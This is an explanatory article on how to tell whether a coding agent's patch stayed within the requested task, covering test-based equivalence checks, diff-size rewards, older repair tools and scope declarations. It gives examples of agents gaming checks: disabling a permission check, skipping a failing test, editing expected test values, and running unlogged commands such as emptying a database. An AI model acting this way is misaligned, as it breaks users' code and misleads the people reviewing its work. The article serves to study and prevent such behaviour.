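Tests can show that two programs differ, but not that they agree on every possible input. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends describing a passing test as evidence about the behavior it tested, not as proof of equivalence.

A proof can cover all inputs for some programs. But no general procedure can take any two programs and always decide whether they are equivalent. To see why, let `P` be any program that needs no input, and suppose that `run` discards its output and any errors:

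```
def f():
    return 0

def g():
    run(P)
    return 0
```

If `P` eventually stops, `g` returns 0, like `f`. If `P` runs forever, `g` never returns. A procedure that could always decide whether `f` and `g` are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Practical tools avoid this limit by handling only restricted kinds of program, checking only inputs up to a certain size, or sometimes returning "unknown". A tool could, for instance, prove that Patch A and the `zip` rewrite always behave the same on Python lists, but that proof wouldn't cover other input types. Python's `deque`, a kind of queue, supports the indexing that Patch A uses but not the slicing (`xs[1:]`) that the rewrite uses, so only Patch A works on it.

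A bug fix has to change some behavior, so it also shouldn't be fully equivalent to the old code. Patch A, for example, must return different results from the original on every list of two or more numbers. A useful proof would have to show that the fix changed only the intended behavior, which requires specifying that behavior precisely.

### Which differences did the request call for?

The simplest way to find unintended changes in behavior is to compare the patch with a trusted fix. PatchDiff, which Wang and colleagues built, uses the developers' patch as the trusted fix. A language model receives both patches and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude results that vary at random. Comparing patches this way works for auditing a benchmark, but a programmer who asks an agent for a fix doesn't have a trusted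 one yet.

Another way is to compare the patch with a smaller version, which test-guided patch reduction can produce. For Patch B, the smaller version is Patch A. Both contain the requested fix, so any difference in their behavior comes from the conversion line.

Goel and colleagues used this approach on the blocks of code that SWE-bench's tests did not require. They had GPT-6.1 Sol write inputs on which to run the program with and without each block. Of the 3,559 blocks they checked, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the tested ones. The other 11% were redundant code, such as duplicate checks. The researchers did not determine how much of the unneeded code in these patches was harmful.

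A tool can also compare each difference with the written purpose of the change. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, built a tool called Testora. It uses syntax trees to skip pull requests that change only comments or documentation, and checks the rest in three steps:

1. A model writes tests for the changed code.
2. Testora runs them on both versions and keeps the differences that appear again when it repeats the test.
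3. A model reads the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and decides whether each difference was intended.

One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, let a function that calculates entropy accept more types of array. Testora found that the function's result for the same data had changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora labeled the difference unintended. Another pull request changed the last digits of a result, but its description mentioned better precision, so Testora labeled that difference intended.

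Testora took 12.3 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees per pull request, on average. About four in ten of its warnings were false alarms (58% precision), and it missed about four in ten of the unintended differences (60% recall).

The request for `pair_sums` doesn't mention missing values, so Testora could correctly flag Patch B's result on `[1, None, 3]` but also wrongly flag the new error that Patch A raises on `[1, 2, None]`.

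It could also miss Patch B's change if the agent wrote the pull request's description. If the description says "Fix the range and skip missing values", the unrequested change looks intended. A tool that checks an agent's work should therefore compare the patch with the user's original request.

Asking the agent to identify its own unneeded changes is less reliable. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own patches and drop anything they couldn't justify. About 66% of the code blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but they dropped only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. This test used a stricter definition of "unneeded", which excludes code that changes behavior in the same way as the developers' fix.

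### How often are the differences harmful?

PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench behaved differently from the developers' fix. Running all the projects' existing tests would have missed most of these patches. Wang and colleagues then inspected a sample of 77 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke unrelated behavior while fixing the issue | 11 |
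| Wrong: fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: added an unrelated change in behavior | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a clear coding mistake | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

22 of the 77 patches (28.6%) were definitely wrong. If the rest were similar, about 11% of all patches that passed SWE-bench would be wrong, and the agents' reported success rates would be about six percentage points too high.

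One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one mode, the library sometimes rejected valid points because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the library also accepted points that really had them.

The 51 uncertain patches differed from the developers' fixes in ways that the issues did not address. For example, one Matplotlib issue did not specify whether part of a figure should remain available after a program loaded the figure from a file. The uncertain patch cleared that part, while the developers' fix kept it.

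Over-editing explains a minority of these differences. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from the agent making an extra change that the developers had not. In 13 of those, the agent had handled additional situations, as Patch B does. Only four patches differed because they left out a change. The most common cause, in 36 patches, was that the agent and the developers had implemented the same change differently.

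Extra changes caused the faults in eight of the 22 wrong patches. The sample is too small to show how much more dangerous extra changes are than other differences. The agents are older than those in Goel and colleagues' study, so the rates may have changed.

An unintended change in behavior isn't always harmful. Testora helped Pradel find 30 pull requests with such changes among hundreds submitted to four Python projects. Of these, 19 introduced a bug and 11 fixed one. Pradel reported 13 of the bugs to the projects' developers, who confirmed 10 and had fixed eight by the time he published.

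When the request doesn't make clear whether a behavior change was wanted, a detector can still help the code's owner decide by showing the change's effect. The owner of `pair_sums` might overlook the conversion line in a diff, but would be less likely to overlook a report that `[1, None, 3]` used to raise an error and now returns `[4.0]`.

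## Is a small diff a good sign that a model stayed within its task?

A small diff is a good sign when the task is to fix a local bug and thorough tests confirm the fix. It is unreliable on other tasks, because a single changed line can go beyond what the user authorized and a simple request can require changes to dozens of files. A diff also doesn't show anything an agent did besides editing the project's files.

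### The case for diff size

A program can compute edit distance in a fraction of a second, and the result is the same every time. The measurement also needs no judge that a model could learn to influence. These advantages matter in training, where many thousands of attempts may have to be scored.

Edit distance also agrees with people. The programmers who compared patches for Zhu and colleagues nearly always preferred the one with the smaller excess.

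Small diffs also limit how much can go wrong unnoticed, because a reviewer has time to think through everything that one changed line affects.

The evidence of agreement comes from a narrow setting, though. Both patches in each pair fixed the same planted bug, so the scope was clear and the programmers only had to see which patch went further beyond it. Their preference for edits like Patch A over edits like Patch B doesn't show that a one-line edit to another program does what its owner asked.

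### Four edits, two wrong answers

The table compares four edits. The first two come from earlier examples, and the last two are invented.

| Request | Edit | Size of the diff | Within the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the range in `pair_sums` | Patch A | 1 line | Yes |
| Fix an off-by-one error | GPT-5.4's repair, with new validation and resampling | 60 lines added, 5 deleted | No |
| Let people delete their own reports | Turn off the permission check | 1 line | No |
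| Rename a function used in 40 files | Update the function and every call to it | At least 40 lines | Yes |

Diff size gives the right answer for the first two edits and the wrong one for the others. The permission check shows how a small edit can do serious damage:

```
def delete_report(user, report):
    if not user.is_admin:
        raise PermissionError
    report.delete()
```

Only administrators can delete reports. A programmer asks a model to let people delete their own reports too, and supplies a test in which a report's owner deletes it. The right fix extends the condition:

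```
-    if not user.is_admin:
+    if not user.is_admin and report.owner != user:
```

The model could also pass the test by turning the check off:

```
-    if not user.is_admin:
+    if False:
```

The harmful patch lets anyone delete any report. Both patches change one line, but the harmful one takes four token edits and the right fix takes six. With the right fix as the reference, the harmful patch has an excess of −0.008. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, it would score 0.108, compared with 0.100 for the right fix. A test in which an unauthorized user tries to delete a report would expose the problem, but only if someone had written that test.

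A model can also make a failing test stop failing by skipping it:

```
+@pytest.mark.skip
 def test_pair_sums():
```

The test runner no longer reports a failure, but the loop in `pair_sums` still stops one pair early. A benchmark that runs its own copy of the tests would catch this, though a programmer who only checks that nothing failed might miss the bug.

For the rename, by contrast, a limit on changed lines would block the correct edit and favor a shortcut, such as keeping the old function and adding one line that makes the new name point to it. Both names would then work and the tests would pass, but the programmer who wanted to get rid of the old name would still have to do the whole rename.

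Comparing the model's edit with a developer's own rename would solve this, because the developer's diff would be just as long. But such tasks are easy to leave out of training. Zhong and colleagues used only pull requests that changed at most five files, and left out any function that the pull request renamed or removed, so their results don't show how well the CROCODIL reward would work for a rename across 40 files.

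### Work that the request implies

Suppose a programmer asks a model to make `pair_sums` return a tuple (a Python sequence that can't be modified) instead of a list. Any code that appends to the result will break, so the model has to update it. The existing test will fail too, because Python doesn't treat `(3, 5)` and `[3, 5]` as equal. Updating the calling code and the test is part of the task, even though the programmer didn't mention either.

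A change to a test can also hide a bug. If the request is to fix the range, changing the expected result from `[3, 5]` to `[3]` makes the faulty function pass. That edit is about as small as changing `[3, 5]` to `(3, 5)` and affects the same line, so a reviewer needs the request to tell which edit is legitimate.

A small edit can also have a large effect. Changing one version number in a project's list of dependencies can bring in thousands of lines of new code, none of which appear in the diff.

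### Actions that leave no trace in the diff

Coding agents run commands as well as edit files. An agent could fix `pair_sums` with Patch A after emptying a shared database to get the test to run, or after uploading the project's code to an outside service. In both cases, the diff would show only one changed line. Diffs also usually leave out files that version control is set to ignore, which often include local settings and passwords.

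These actions can be harder to reverse than an edit. A programmer can undo any line in a diff by restoring the earlier version, but may have no copy of deleted data. To judge whether the agent stayed within its task, a reviewer also needs a record of the commands it ran. The software that runs the agent should keep this record, because the agent's summary may leave something out.

### Minimal repairs before language models

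Researchers in automatic program repair were already looking for the smallest patch a decade ago. In *DirectFix*, Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015) proposed that simple repairs are less likely to change behavior that was already correct. Their tool translates the program and its tests into a logical formula, then uses a solver to search for a version that passes the tests while keeping as much of the original structure as possible.

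The table compares DirectFix with SemFix on 44 bugs that both tools could repair. SemFix is an earlier tool that chooses a suspicious place in the program, then accepts any repair there that passes the tests. Edit size is the number of elements added to or deleted from the program's syntax tree.

| Result | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
| Average edit size | 2.31 | 6.36 |
| Repairs equivalent to the correct program | 53% | 17% |
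| Repairs that caused a regression | 31% | 54% |

This supports the idea that smaller repairs are safer, but the tools differ in how they search for a repair, so size may not explain the whole gap. Most of the bugs needed only small fixes, which suits DirectFix, yet nearly a third of its repairs still broke something.

An example from Mechtaev and colleagues shows how much the method depends on the tests. A function should report whether a character `c` appears in a string `s` at any position up to `k`, but its loop stops one position early. The right fix is to change `j < k` to `j <= k`. A bad fix leaves the loop alone and replaces the comparison `s[j] == c` with checks for "?" and "!", the two characters that the tests use as `c`. The bad fix is larger than the right one because it needs two comparisons.

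*Qlose* (D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh, 2016) changes the example so that every test searches for "?". The bad fix then needs only one comparison, `c == '?'`, which makes it the same size as the right fix, so edit size no longer distinguishes the two.

Their tool, Qlose, therefore also measures how much a repair changes the way the program runs. It compares the original and repaired programs step by step on the tests that both pass. It counts the steps at which the two are at different lines or hold different values, then adds the difference in the number of steps. When the function searches for "?" in `aba?gc`, the original takes ten steps and the bad fix takes four. Two of the bad fix's steps differ from the original's and it runs six fewer steps, so its distance is 8. The right fix runs exactly as the original did, so its distance is 0.

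D'Antoni and colleagues tested Qlose on 11 programs, most of them by students. Minimizing edit size alone gave the repair they wanted for six programs, and minimizing both edit size and the change in behavior gave it for all 11. The programs had only four to ten lines, and the researchers themselves decided which repairs were desirable, based on what they thought each programmer had intended.

Qlose's measure also needs a test that the unrepaired program passes. The only test for `pair_sums` fails on the original function, so the measure would have no run to compare.

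### Why the smallest passing patch can miss the cause

Another of the student programs finds the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. In simplified form, it is:

```
def largest_gap(a):
    h = a[0]
    l = 0
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        h = max(h, a[i])
        l = min(l, a[i])
    return h - l
```

The mistake is that `l`, which holds the smallest number so far, starts at 0 even if 0 isn't in the list. For `[3, 5]`, the function returns 5 instead of 2. The right fix is to start `l` at `a[0]`.

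When Qlose minimized only edit size, it changed the loop to start at 0 instead of 1. This edit is slightly smaller, and it passed the tests. It helps with a list such as `[-3, 5]`, where the original program never compares `l` with the first number. But `[3, 5]` still gives 5, because `l` still starts at 0.

Tests check for a bug's symptoms, and a patch can remove a symptom without correcting the mistake behind it. If the tests don't include an input on which that patch and a proper fix behave differently, both pass, and a preference for small diffs favors the shorter one. For some bugs, the shorter one is the patch that hides the symptom, because it adds a single condition while the proper fix has to change several places.

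Sometimes the shortest way to remove a bug's symptom is to delete the feature that shows it. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) studied three tools that tried out changes to a program until its tests passed. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found that its patches were correct for only two.

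Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. The same was true of 37 of 44 passing patches from RSRepair and 22 of 27 from AE, the other two tools. Some of the patches removed important checks or created new security vulnerabilities.

To test how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes a function return early, or forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, as in the patch that turns off the permission check. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three of them, while GenProg found passing patches for 18. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* (2016) that SPR, a newer repair tool, still deleted functionality in many of its passing patches.

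None of the three tools could use a written request the way a language model can, so the rates don't apply to current models. But the same incentive exists for current models if a reward combines weak tests with a preference for small edits, because deleting an untested check can then earn a high score.

Qi and colleagues also question a human study in which programmers found GenProg's patches easier to maintain than human-written ones. That result is less surprising if most of the patches only removed functionality. The study did not indicate whether the programmers noticed that the patches were wrong. People can therefore find a patch easy to work with even when it removes something the program needs.

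### Developers' patches contain unrelated changes too

A developer's own patch may not be a better guide to scope than the smallest passing one, because developers often make tangled commits, which combine changes made for different purposes. In *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four people labeled each changed line, and a label was accepted if at least three agreed.

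Only 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits modified code to fix the bug. Among changes to production code, which excludes tests and documentation, the share was 66% to 87%.

This makes a developer's patch a lenient standard. Suppose the developer who fixed `pair_sums` had also chosen to skip missing values, and committed Patch B. With that commit as the reference, Patch B's CROCODIL reward would rise from 0.08 to 0.75. Patch A would still score higher, at 0.99, because the reward always favors smaller edits, but the model would lose much less reward for adding a conversion that nobody requested.

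Removing the unrelated lines by hand would help, but people don't always agree on which lines are unrelated. The labelers actively disagreed on about 11% of lines. They were also judging whether a line helped fix the bug, which is a narrower question than whether it was within the task. For example, a new test doesn't change the faulty code, but the project's owner may expect one with every fix.

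### A similar problem in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have studied a broader version of this problem: how to keep an agent from causing unwanted side effects. A standard example is a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. One proposed solution is to penalize the agent for any difference between the state of the world and a baseline, such as how the world would be if the agent had done nothing.

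An agent has to change the world to do its task, so a penalty on changes also penalizes the task. Since doing nothing incurs no penalty, the agent's best choice is to stay idle if the penalty is too strong. Raw edit size has the same flaw because it is measured from the original code, so a model that changes nothing gets the best score.

Excess edit distance uses a better baseline, the minimal repair, so the necessary change doesn't add to the score. But there is usually no such baseline for a robot crossing a room or an agent adding a feature.

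If the baseline is instead the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty also counts changes that other people make in the meantime, and the agent can reduce the penalty by undoing them. A coding agent could do this by reverting a fix that a colleague merged while it was working.

Some proposals give more weight to effects that are hard to reverse, so they penalize breaking a vase more than moving it. Edit distance has no such weights, so it counts turning off the permission check, which takes four token edits, as a smaller change than harmlessly renaming a variable that appears five times.

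### Penalizing changes outside a target region

A reward can penalize changes according to where they occur. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, use this approach for a narrow task. One model writes a snippet of changed code, and a second, smaller model merges it into the full file without altering anything else. The snippet determines which region of the file should change. The second model's reward is:

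```
reward = max(0, 1 - 0.25 * patch_errors - 0.35 * side_effects)
```

`patch_errors` is the number of wrong lines inside the region, and `side_effects` is the number of lines changed outside it. One changed line outside the region lowers the reward to 0.65, while one wrong line inside lowers it to 0.75. Three changed lines outside the region bring the reward to 0, so further changes there don't reduce it.

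This reward can also favor inaction. If a missing change counts as one wrong line, a model that does nothing when it should change one line scores 0.75. A model that makes the change correctly but also alters one other line scores 0.65.

The penalty had no visible advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in reducing side effects. Changes outside the region accounted for 36.19% of classified errors for the model trained with the penalty, compared with 41.75% for the model trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues caution that these shares don't establish fewer side effects, and both convert to 38 failures out of 1,637 test cases. The untrained model had 322, so both kinds of training helped.

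A region is also much harder to define for an ordinary request. Patch B's conversion line is outside the region for `pair_sums` if the region is the `return` line, but inside it if the region is the whole function. The edit that turns off the permission check is on the same line that the right fix has to change, so no choice of region would separate the two edits.

In Jiang and colleagues' system, the first model writes a snippet containing the change, and the second model copies it into the file. If the snippet contained Patch B's conversion line, the second model would get the full reward for copying it. The reward checks the second model's edit against the snippet, but it doesn't check the snippet against the user's request. It also covers only one file at a time.

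### Tracing each change to the request

A reviewer, or a model acting as one, can also check which part of the request each change in the diff serves. In Patch B, the corrected range serves the request, but the conversion line doesn't. In the 40-file rename, every change serves the request, so the length of the diff isn't a sign of over-editing.

Tracing should also go the other way, from each part of the request to a change that fulfills it. That would expose a no-op, or the shortcut that keeps the old function name. A rubric can do much the same by listing the requirements before anyone grades the patch.

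This method needs the original request and a reviewer who understands both it and the code. It can fail when a change serves the request but goes too far. Turning off the permission check lets people delete their own reports, as requested, but the reviewer also has to ask what else the change allows. Running the old and new code as someone who doesn't own the report would answer that question.

A model that traces its own changes back to the task may invent a reason for each one. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify their patches, the models kept most of the unneeded code.

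### Declaring the scope in advance

The user and the agent can instead agree on limits before the agent starts. For `pair_sums`, they might be:

```
Files that may change:  sums.py
Behavior to preserve:   errors on missing values, number types
Tests:                  may run, may not change
Other commands:         none
```

Software can enforce most of these limits. The rule about tests would stop the agent from skipping a test, and the rule about commands would stop it from emptying a database, which no measure of the diff could detect. The limits on behavior are harder to enforce because someone has to write tests for them. Without those tests, Patch B would be allowed, since it changes only `sums.py`.

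Declaring a scope requires knowing where the work will be, which is often unclear until somebody has investigated the bug. If the limits are too narrow, the agent can't update a caller that its fix would break, but limits that cover the whole project exclude almost nothing. The agent could ask for wider limits as it learns more, but then someone has to judge each request.

### Asking the user

Sometimes neither the code nor the request settles what is in scope. Only the owner of `pair_sums` can say whether it should skip missing values, and the agent can find out with one short question. But to ask it, the agent must recognize that there is a choice to make. A model that regards Patch B's conversion line as routine tidying won't think to ask.

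Questions also take up the user's time. If an agent asks about every small decision, the user may start approving its suggestions without reading them. And when an agent works overnight, there may be nobody to answer.

The agent can often finish the requested work and leave the optional change to the owner. It could submit Patch A and add a note that `pair_sums` stops with an error on missing values. If the owner wants missing values skipped, that is easy to add later.

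This doesn't work when the agent can't do the task without the answer, or when a wrong guess would be hard to reverse. For example, a user might ask the agent to let people delete their own reports, but not say whether that includes reports colleagues are still using. The agent should ask before it writes the code, because some of those reports may already be deleted by the time the user answers.
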